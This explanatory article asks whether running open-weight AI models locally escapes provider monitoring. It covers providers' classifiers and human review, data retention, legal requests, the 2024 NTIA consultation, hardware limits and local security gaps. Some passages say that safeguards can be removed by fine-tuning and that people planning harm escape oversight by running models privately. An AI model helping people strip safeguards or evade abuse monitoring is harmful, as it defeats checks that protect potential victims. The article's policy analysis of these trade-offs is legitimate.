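# Running open-weight AI models locally to avoid monitoring by AI providers

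## What can an AI provider see, and what changes when a model runs on your own machine?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run. Most people instead use AI through a website or an app such as ChatGPT, where a company's servers compute the reply. That company, the provider, can read what its users write, and may store it, close an account over it or pass it to the police. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no provider, so no company can do any of this. Supporters of open weights, including Meta, Mozilla and many open-source developers, consider this a gain for privacy. Critics answer that a person planning harm gets the same privacy and escapes monitoring that might have caught them.

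### Weights, prompts and inference

A language model produces text by arithmetic, in a process called inference. Software splits the prompt (the text a user submits) into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. It combines these with the model's weights to estimate which token is likely to come next, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights are also numbers, many billions of them in a large model, which the developer's software adjusts during training over a vast number of examples. Once training ends, the weights are a very large file, and anyone who has the file and strong enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

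Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider's server, but the server ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can compute a reply. Whoever operates the machine running the model can therefore normally read the prompt, regardless of who trained the model. Confidential computing, which processes the prompt in a sealed part of the server's hardware, aims to prevent even the operator from reading it, but the provider has to build this into its service.

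A provider that can read every prompt does not have a person read each one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limits access to authorised staff and contractors, who may open a consumer's chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user who has asked for support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It advises users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review.

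### How a provider monitors use

In its privacy policy for US consumers, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to monitor any content users submit. Software does the first round of checking. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the tools include classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as a violent threat or a harmless question), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal material. The systems look at a user's behaviour as well as single messages, since several conversations together can show a worrying pattern that no single message reveals.

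When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or decide that the user has broken the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI is also adding a milder, automatic response. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

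Human review is the step most likely to fall behind. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to review millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

Providers nonetheless close a very large number of accounts. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of those appealed. The total includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported countries, which Anthropic does not count separately. One person can also open many accounts, so the total does not show how many dangerous people were banned.

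When their checks find child sexual abuse material, both companies report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same period, of which 12,614 came from hash matching, which detects only material already in a database.

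OpenAI notifies law enforcement when its staff judge that a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. They may do so even if the user hasn't specified a target, method or time. Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

A Canadian case shows each step of this monitoring, from automated detection to the decision whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who, according to the police, went on to kill eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI told the Canadian minister Evan Solomon that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect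 Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the decision within weeks of the killings, and the Canadian government threatened legislation unless the company made changes. OpenAI has since changed its referral rules, and said in a statement quoted by The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that it would report the account under the new ones. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings, but a lower threshold for referral means that the police will see more conversations, including those of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

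Less is public about how Anthropic makes such decisions. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two conversations that the company reported to police within six weeks and complains that it has published no threshold for doing so. This comes from one commentator's blog, and two cases are few. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of Anthropic's most advanced models after the company agreed, among other conditions, to report any malicious activity to the government, according to a letter described by the German broadcaster DW.

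### Retention and legal orders

How long a provider keeps a conversation depends largely on whether it flags anything in it. Ordinary chats stay in a ChatGPT account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It also deletes "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for chats that a user deletes. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation, however, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI may also keep content from banned accounts, and its policy sets no time limit.

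Business customers get different terms. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete data automatically within 30 days for customers who reach its models through an API, which lets other companies' software connect to them. Some customers negotiate an agreement under which Anthropic retains nothing, except as needed to comply with the law or enforce its rules.

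A court can override all of these periods. On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order arose from a lawsuit by the New York Times, and most of the affected users had no connection to the case. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI did not tell its users until 5 June.

Investigators can also demand data about a particular person. The companies distinguish content requests, typically search warrants for prompts and replies, from non-content requests, typically subpoenas for a name, an email address or payment details. OpenAI received 13 content requests in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025 it received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, along with 620 non-content requests and 28 emergency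 requests. Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received 20 requests for non-content data and two for content, and it produced the content both times.

These numbers are growing fast but are still tiny compared with the number of people who use the services. They also exclude some demands. US law lets the companies report national security orders only in broad ranges (0 to 249 for OpenAI in the second half of 2025). Private litigants can also serve subpoenas. In its guidance for litigants' lawyers, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing anything, if the law allows it and OpenAI considers notice appropriate.

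OpenAI's rules for answering government requests are much stricter than its rules for contacting the authorities itself. When a government asks for data, OpenAI (2026) discloses it only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. But its privacy policy also lets the company share a user's data with the authorities if it determines, in its "sole discretion", that the user has broken its terms or the law. OpenAI made 200 or more police referrals in three months of 2026, compared with the 146 content requests it received in the six months before. Someone worried about disclosure should probably consider the provider's own reviewers at least as much as warrants.

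### What changes when a developer releases the weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, published a report on open-weight models in July 2024 after a public consultation. The report lists three consequences of making weights widely available.

Other people can modify the model. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), for instance on a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it, by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them, or merge it with other models. All this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. People can use the same techniques to remove safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, and then share the altered model. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, for example with cleverly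 worded prompts, but the NTIA judges that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

The developer can also no longer see how people use the model, moderate that use, or take the weights back. A website can remove its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so there was no central copy to withdraw even at the start.

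Users can run open-weight models on computers of their choosing. According to the NTIA, this lets hospitals and banks use a model without sharing their data with its developer, but it also makes it harder for anyone to monitor use and misuse. These effects are hard to separate because a provider's classifiers find dangerous prompts by scanning harmless ones too. Running a model locally hides a patient's notes from the provider, along with everything else that passes through the same machine. Any caution the developer trained into the weights remains until somebody removes it.

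The NTIA is right to claim only that users can avoid sharing data with "the developers of the model", because the computing power may come from either "a local machine" or a cloud service run by another company.

### One question, three places to send it

Suppose a journalist has a confidential document leaked from a ministry. She wants an AI model to summarise it and point out passages that might reveal the source.

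She could paste it into a closed model's chat service. The provider would then store the document on its servers and scan it with software. Most likely nothing more would happen, and the text would stay in her account until she deleted it. If the document dealt with explosives, for example, a classifier might flag it, a reviewer might then read it, and the provider might keep it for years. An investigator looking for the leaker could serve a warrant on the provider. Anthropic would tell her about the demand unless it believed that the law forbade this or that there was an emergency, and it encourages agencies to go to the customer first. If she used her newspaper's business account, its administrators might also be able to open the chat.

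Or she might choose an open-weight model because she has heard that such models are private, and use it through the website of a third-party host, a company that runs a model it did not develop. The host can see everything she sends because it does the inference. The model's developer sees nothing unless the host passes it on. Whether the host scans prompts and how long it stores them depend on its own terms, which could be stricter or laxer than OpenAI's. Changing which company holds the document may be worth doing if she trusts the host more, but it is a much smaller gain than she expected.

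Her remaining option is to download the weights and run the model on her laptop. She can then switch off the internet connection and still get her summary. This no longer takes a specialist with racks of hardware. The software engineer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with about 27 billion weights, on his laptop. No company receives the document, and none can close her account or report her. But a court can still order her to produce what is on the machine.

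| | Closed model's provider | Third-party host of an open-weight model | Model on her laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the question? | The provider | The host | The journalist, and anyone who gets into the laptop |
| Who can keep it? | The provider, usually for up to 30 days after she deletes it and longer after a flag | The host, for as long as its terms allow | The journalist, if her software saves a history |
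| Who can act on it? | The provider, by banning her or telling the police | The host, in the same ways | No company |
| Who might get a legal order to hand it over? | The provider or the journalist | The host or the journalist | The journalist |

The model in the second and third columns can be exactly the same file. Open weights allow a model to run locally, but the NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If the document is long and difficult and her laptop can run only a small model, she may get a poor summary. The obvious remedy is a larger open-weight model, but unless her newspaper owns hardware that can run it, she would have to use somebody else's servers.

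## Who says that local models protect privacy, and what do they claim?

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and to report back with recommendations. The department's NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March. It counted 332 responses, which already contain much of the privacy case that supporters of open weights still make in 2026.

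Question 1(d) asked whether some ways of using an open-weight model bring more benefit or more risk than others. It listed web applications, APIs, local hosting and "edge deployment" (running the model on a device such as a phone). This was the natural place to argue that local use protects privacy, but the question did not prompt anyone to do so. The consultation mostly treated privacy as something that open weights might endanger. Question 2(c) asked what risks to privacy releasing them could create, and none of the questions about benefits mentioned privacy. Supporters had to raise the privacy benefit themselves, and most did so briefly.

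### What supporters filed

Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model the year before, answered question 1(d). It wrote that local hosting can offer a level of security that an API cannot, because no data goes back to the model provider or to a company that has built a product on the model. Meta was referring to organisations that must keep confidential, sensitive or classified information under their own control. Its example was Meditron, a medical model that Swiss researchers built on Llama 2. Meta said that Meditron and similar models rely on open weights so that private clinical data can stay on local machines.

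In the same answer, Meta acknowledged that APIs give a company several ways to check a model's outputs and its users' behaviour. It replied that open release lets more people examine the model. That is true, but it doesn't replace the checks, because an outside researcher who may find a flaw in Llama 2 still cannot see that a stranger is asking a private copy for help with a crime.

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing models, made a stronger claim. It wrote that local hosting takes care of "any privacy and sensitive information concerns", but admitted that it makes it harder for a model's supplier to notice users breaking the terms. In response to question 2(c), it argued that the privacy risks of using these models come chiefly from APIs that store what users send. It cited OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT outage in March 2023, and the ban that Italy's data protection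 authority imposed on ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's data collection. A user who sends nothing to OpenAI avoids both problems. But "any" is too strong, because someone who gets into the user's computer can read whatever is on it.

Local hosting also protects only the user's privacy. Hugging Face acknowledged that models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and running a model locally does nothing for the people those details describe. They may even lose some protection, because the monitoring that intrudes on users may occasionally protect the people they ask about. Meta noted that the company running a closed model can classify prompts to catch attempts to extract personal information or to track someone from their past locations. Meta added that repeated attacks still got past these measures.

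Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave the most precise account of which data local deployment protects. Its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) identified two points at which data could leak. During fine-tuning, an organisation gives the model examples that may include confidential records. During use, people send it prompts and documents, and its answers may be just as revealing. Local deployment keeps all of this from third parties. Stability AI thought this would matter most in regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and legal services, and cited a survey in which more than a third of firms called sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to using language models. The survey came from Predibase, which sold tools for adapting open models, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

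Other supporters made narrower versions of the argument. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, pointed to uses that need strict privacy, such as medicine, government benefits and personal finance, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. GitHub (2024), the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, observed that people can further train an open-weight model on data they are not allowed to share, including data that has to stay inside government. It also acknowledged that malicious users might turn to such models to escape a provider's filters and monitoring.

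The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, gave the subject less attention than one might expect. It noted that some models, such as Mistral 7B, had become small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone, so that "data need not travel the internet or go to anyone's cloud". But it made this point in a parenthesis, in a list that also included greater speed and offline use. The list comes in a passage on innovation, which the group treated as one of three main benefits of open models, along with distributing power and ensuring transparency.

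### A minor theme

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, summarised 31 of the comments in a sentence or two each. Only two of these summaries, those for EleutherAI and Stability AI, mention privacy as a benefit. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center seems more interested in independent evaluation and competition. The summaries leave things out, including what Meta and Hugging Face wrote about local hosting, but they give a fair idea of what supporters most wanted the government to hear. Meta's list of the benefits of open models covered the economy, cybersecurity, freedom of expression, scientific research, national security and foreign policy.

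Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for privacy, but it made a different case in this consultation. Its own account, *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, lists the benefits of openness as "innovation, competition, and accountability". Mozilla compares the concentrated AI industry to the browser market it originally set out to open up. In 2025, it gave the White House similar advice, complaining that closed models leave users and developers with little insight or control. Mozilla does support local use in practice. Hugging Face's submission cites llamafile, a Mozilla project for running language models on one's own computer.

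The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also filed a comment, under its legal name, AH Capital Management. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the firm argued that open models promote innovation, lower barriers to entry and protect against bias. The firm's later statements are largely about China. Nolan (2025) reported in *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'* that Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners, had warned that Chinese dominance of open-source AI was a geopolitical and competitive problem for the United States. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the firm says that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones.

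The NTIA gave confidentiality more prominence than most commenters had. Its summary lists three benefits of open-weight models, the last being that people can use them "without sharing data with third parties". This wording is too broad, since a hospital that runs its model on a rented server usually does share data with a third party. The NTIA did not treat the benefit as decisive, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out such restrictions permanently.

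### Hospitals, private users and dissidents

Supporters often group three claims under the word "privacy," each about different people who face different risks.

The most common claim is that **institutions can keep confidential data in house**. Meta, Stability AI, GitHub and EleutherAI all made some version of it. The claim holds only if a hospital or bank has the hardware and staff to run a good enough model, and its own security is at least as good as the provider's. Local hosting is a big improvement on doctors pasting patients' notes into a consumer chatbot, but a smaller one if the hospital could instead sign a contract under which the provider retains almost nothing.

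An institution that runs its own model can still monitor the people who use it. A hospital can log every prompt and discipline a doctor who looks up a neighbour, so the doctor may have no more privacy than before. This makes the institutional claim the easiest to reconcile with concern about misuse, because the hospital can check for misuse in place of the provider, as long as it does so. Meditron is therefore poor evidence for letting people use AI unmonitored.

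Stability AI also claimed that **individuals can escape companies' retention and use of their chats**. It offered local models as an alternative to services that "harness or harvest personal data". The Center for Democracy & Technology's remark about the cloud and Hugging Face's complaint about APIs that store users' data make a similar point. In this case, nobody takes over the monitoring from the provider, because the user isn't running the model through an employer.

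This claim assumes that ordinary people can run a model worth using. Hugging Face itself cautioned that people without enough computing power or skill may be unable to use weights that are free to download. The models that fitted on a phone in 2024 also performed poorly. Stability AI wrote that some of them reached nearly half of GPT-4's performance in tests of reasoning or comprehension at about a thousandth of the size. Its figures came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 scored about 86% and blind guessing earns 25%, because each question has four options. Half of GPT-4's score is about 43%, which is above chance but too low to make these models a good substitute. Local models have improved enormously since then, but so have the closed models people compare them with.

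The boldest claim is that **dissidents and journalists can escape governments that obtain data from companies**. The 2024 documents do little more than hint at it. In its request for comment, the NTIA suggested that open models give individuals and civil society groups tools "to resist authoritarian regimes", but did not explain how. GitHub wrote that people can pass models around without relying on websites that a government can block, which makes censorship harder. But GitHub was writing about access to information, which is a different problem from surveillance. A foreign chatbot could help someone get a censored answer while making it harder to keep the question secret.

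The security engineer Micah Lee and the human rights advocate Alex Gladstein have since made the surveillance argument explicitly. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the agents that activists need, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Many activists have nothing more powerful than a phone, so to use a larger model, they need someone to supply a better computer or must go back to trusting a company's server.

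The argument also depends on the government getting the data from a company. That is a realistic fear, since OpenAI now receives far more official requests for users' conversations than it did in 2024, though its totals don't show how many of these requests were about journalists or activists. With a local model, the company has no conversations to hand over. But a local model protects much less against police who can seize the laptop, which is the more likely danger for some dissidents.

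### The 2026 letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and addressed in effect to US policymakers, is the most prominent recent statement in favour of open weights. Its concerns are much closer to the hospital's than to the dissident's. The signatories argue that open weights allow organisations "to control their own data" and to deploy models wherever their business requires. They make this point in a paragraph about customers who fear becoming locked into a single provider. The letter does not contain the words "privacy" or "surveillance".

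The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that closed models can also fail or leak. This is a reasonable argument about security, but it doesn't address what should happen when a private user does something that a provider would have noticed.

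An early copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on Nvidia's website lists Andreessen Horowitz, Dell, Hugging Face and IBM among the signatories, but not Amazon, AMD or Google. By August the list had grown to well over 200 names, including Amazon, AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google both run large services through which they can read what users write, but they also release some models openly, such as OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper and Google's Gemma family. The letter doesn't require them to change how they monitor their own users. A company can sign it and still believe that its chatbot needs close supervision, so a signature is weak evidence that the company supports unmonitored use.

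### What supporters stand to gain

Many of these supporters have money at stake. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz describes itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Restrictions on open weights could reduce the value of those investments. Stability AI funds its research by helping customers adapt and run its models.

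Nvidia sells the processors that most large models run on. It profits from closed models too, but local use may bring it extra customers. Thousands of people can share a provider's processors, while a hospital that wants to run a model locally has to buy its own hardware, which may stand idle at night. Dell and Lenovo, which also signed the letter, sell computers for local use.

Several other signatories have a clear commercial interest in open weights but a much weaker one in local privacy, because they make money when people don't run the models at home. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out servers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host models for customers. The letter describes open-weight models as ones that people can run "on their own infrastructure", but for these companies' customers that may mean a rented machine in someone else's data centre.

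Meta's position is the most awkward. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it has less to lose than OpenAI if access to models becomes cheap, and GitHub told the NTIA that open weights may lower prices in this way. Meta also runs its own AI assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements they see, which gives anyone persuaded by Meta's case for local hosting a good reason to avoid the assistant.

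Meta also did not promise to keep releasing weights. It told the NTIA in 2024 that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced", and that given the cost of training, it might not make business sense to release some models at all. People who rely on local models for privacy depend on companies still finding it worthwhile to release them. They can keep the models they have already downloaded, but these will gradually fall behind newer ones.

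These interests do not make the central argument wrong. Whether a prompt reaches a provider depends on which computer runs the model, and Meta's advertising revenue does not affect that. A sceptic can disconnect a laptop from the internet and see whether the model still answers. Interests matter more when outsiders cannot easily check a claim, as with a vendor's survey, or when the claim rests on a judgement, such as whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the harm from misuse. Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest too. Andreessen Horowitz warned the NTIA about claims of risk from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". That motive is a reason to check these companies' evidence of misuse carefully, but they could still be right.

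Companies' submissions mention confidential business records far more often than secret political conversations, even though the people having those conversations may have the most to lose. Commercial interests may also explain this emphasis, since banks and hospitals buy hardware, hosting and support, while a dissident with an old phone buys almost nothing.

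## How much privacy does a local model give in practice?

Whether a phone or a server can run a useful model depends mostly on memory. The software reads the model's weights for every token it produces, so the weights have to fit in fast memory (RAM or the graphics card's memory) for the model to run at a tolerable speed.

### What fits on which machine

The weights take up roughly this many bytes:

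number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter, or weight, in 16 bits, so a model with 30 billion parameters is a 60 GB file. Users can shrink the file by quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 15 GB, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because quantisation usually leaves the most sensitive weights at higher precision. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B should take 13.5 GB at 4 bits, but the copy described in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) takes 17 GB.

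| Machine | Open-weight model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 2 GB |
| Laptop or gaming PC with 24 GB of fast memory | Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 14 GB |
| Laptop with 128 GB | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 59 GB |
| Server | GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB |
| Server | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB |
| Server | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

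K2 Horizon is one of the two highest scorers in *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Qwen 3.8 27B came out in August 2026 and is already only fourth in the firm's *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, behind Qwen4 35B A3B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it promised to release the weights, as Willison noted.

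Some users fit larger models into memory by compressing them more heavily. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on Hugging Face's community blog, describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most of its 284 billion parameters in about 2 bits each and takes up 81 GB. But the conversation also needs memory, because the software stores intermediate results for every token so far. According to the post, replies slow down by 30 to 50% past about 10,000 tokens, and the larger models become marginal past 64,000. A journalist with a very long leaked document might therefore run out of memory even though the model fits.

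A local model's speed depends on how fast the machine can read its memory. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) uses the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 38 GB. An Apple chip that reads 400 GB a second can go through those weights 10 or 11 times a second, producing one token each time, which is fast enough for a chat. Many newer models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token and produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on a similar laptop.

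Without a suitable chip, the wait can be very long. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two ordinary PCs whose graphics cards were too small to hold it. One produced 2.36 tokens a second and the other 0.62. On much better hardware, Willison waited 21 minutes for Qwen 3.8 27B to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, because at its default setting the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before its answer. The same reply would take about three hours on the faster PC and eleven on the slower one. A lower reasoning setting would shorten the wait a lot, but *Capacity over TFLOPS* reasonably concludes that such machines suit overnight work, such as summarising a clinic's records, better than conversation.

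### How far local models trail the best ones

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated from several benchmarks that models running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag further behind in real work.

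The gap looks similar a year later, though the evidence is weaker. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) reproduces a forum user's comparison of scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Qwen 3.8 27B, from August 2026, scored 153, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 152, which is a lag of just under nine months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026 for the best open-weight models of any size. Someone who uses only a laptop may therefore give up roughly five months of progress compared with sending the same prompts to a third-party host.

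Models are improving so quickly that a few months can make a big difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best open-weight model matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months old, but scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when the best closed model scored 60.

Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the same firm's index in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Willison pointed out that it was one point behind two open-weight models many times its size. This is remarkable for a model that runs on a laptop, but Artificial Analysis tests uncompressed models on servers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that compression to 4 bits typically lowers scores by 1 to 3 points.

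Users describe a larger loss than that. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the graphics card Ellis bought for his small software business paid for itself within two or three months. He still doesn't trust the local model to work unsupervised, because it gets stuck in endless loops and makes things up, especially when compressed enough to fit a consumer card. Ellis was using earlier Qwen models, but people in the forum discussion also complained about loops in Qwen 3.8 27B.

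### How many ordinary questions a local model can answer

Most people don't need the best model for most questions. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and a small share were exam questions. A model succeeded on a ChatGPT prompt if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and on the other questions if its answer was correct. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, succeeded 71% of the time, up from 23% for the best local model of 2023.

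The paper's headline figure of 88.7% counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right, but a user can't know in advance which one to ask. Lucky guesses also raise the figure. If 20 models guessed at random on an exam question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The 71% appears to be a plain average of the four sets, which gives the exams half the weight, so it isn't really a share of ordinary use.

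The chat result is probably the most relevant to someone who wants to keep personal questions private. The best local model matched or beat Qwen3-235B on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts, while it answered 64.9% of the reasoning problems correctly. But Qwen3-235B was not the best model available, so a closed model might still have told the user more. These figures also cover only single questions, and long conversations put more strain on a small machine.

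Smaller models did worse, with Qwen3-14B succeeding on 60% of the questions and Qwen3-4B on just under half. Many people run models of about this size. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a scan of internet-connected machines running Ollama, a popular program for local models. The most common size range was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and smaller models were close behind.

Gladstein admitted that phone-sized models are too weak for activists' agents, and this still looks right for demanding work. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for routine jobs such as scheduling and structured summaries, but concedes that they lag substantially behind larger models in open-ended scientific reasoning, loosely specified programming and deep knowledge of the world.

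Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest running local and cloud models together. In their simulation, local models could answer about 81% of questions correctly, and with perfect sorting a data centre would take the rest. This saves a lot of energy, but it sends the hard questions off the user's machine, and those may include a complicated medical or legal problem the user wanted to keep private.

### How much open-weight use is local

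There seems to be no public count of how much open-weight use runs locally and how much goes through third-party hosts. Hosts know how many tokens they serve, but nobody receives usage data from an offline laptop, and a download doesn't show whether anyone ran the model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that cloud services process most language-model queries, but their claim also covers closed models.

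Hosting companies probably handle nearly all individual use of the largest open-weight models, since hardly anyone has the required 850 GB of fast memory at home. Even people who set up their own server often rent it. In SentinelLABS's scan, the big cloud companies accounted for 32% of machines, the same share as telecom and residential networks. The true share of rented machines may be lower, because the scan covered only machines that anyone on the internet could reach, and rented ones are probably more likely to be reachable.

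### What a local set-up still exposes

These reachable machines are also the best-measured leak. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everybody. The total could be too high because 36% of the machines appeared only once, and some may be home computers counted again under a new internet address. It is also impossible to say what fraction of Ollama users make this mistake without knowing how many users there are.

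An open server lets strangers use the owner's hardware for free. It becomes a privacy problem when the owner has connected the model to private files. Nearly half of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run other programs or fetch data. A stranger might ask the model which passwords or access keys appear in the owner's code, and the model might answer. SentinelLABS counted the machines where something like this could happen, but did not count actual thefts.

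Far less is known about the programs themselves. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of small models that extract facts from text, cautions that local use alone does not guarantee privacy because of logs, poorly secured disks and telemetry (usage data that a program sends to its maker), but it did not measure any of these. A packet capture, which records a computer's network traffic, could help show whether a chat program transmits anything more than its version number, but published captures of the popular local programs are hard to find. A model that still works when the laptop is disconnected is running locally, but the program could save its telemetry and send it once the connection returns. A cautious user can keep the machine offline or block the program with a firewall.

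That also means giving up web search, which many users want. If the journalist lets her local model look up a name from the leaked document, the search engine receives the name and her internet address. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) shows how easily this happens. He asked a chatbot to find public projects based on a leaked database of about 41,000 US homeland security employees, and it ran a series of web searches before answering. His chatbot ran on a provider's server, but a local model would also have had to search the web. Lee also warns that agents with access to a user's files could delete or share them, and recommends running agents in an isolated virtual machine that contains only the data they need.

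The chat history is another weak point. Providers normally erase a chat soon after the user deletes it, but a local program may keep a copy until the user finds and deletes the file. Anyone who seizes the laptop while it is unlocked can read that copy. Disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't stop malware from reading a prompt as the user types it. Most people at home have no equivalent of the security teams that providers employ to look for intrusions like this. An ordinary user whose laptop is badly out of date could even make private conversations less safe by moving them onto it.

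### Confidential computing

Someone whose computer is too weak to run a good model can use confidential computing instead. Lee recommends Maple AI, which runs open-weight models in trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of a server's hardware. It offers models far too big for most laptops, and a plan with a desktop app costs $20 a month. In the discussion that Local Model Watch describes, some users thought such services made more financial sense than buying expensive hardware, except for people who generate a lot of text every day.

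The hardware encrypts the sealed area's memory, so the provider's administrators, who control the rest of the server, see only scrambled data. But a user at home cannot inspect the server, and a dishonest provider could falsely claim to have this hardware. Remote attestation is meant to solve this problem. When the sealed area starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software the provider has published. If both checks pass, the app sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the sealed area can decrypt it.

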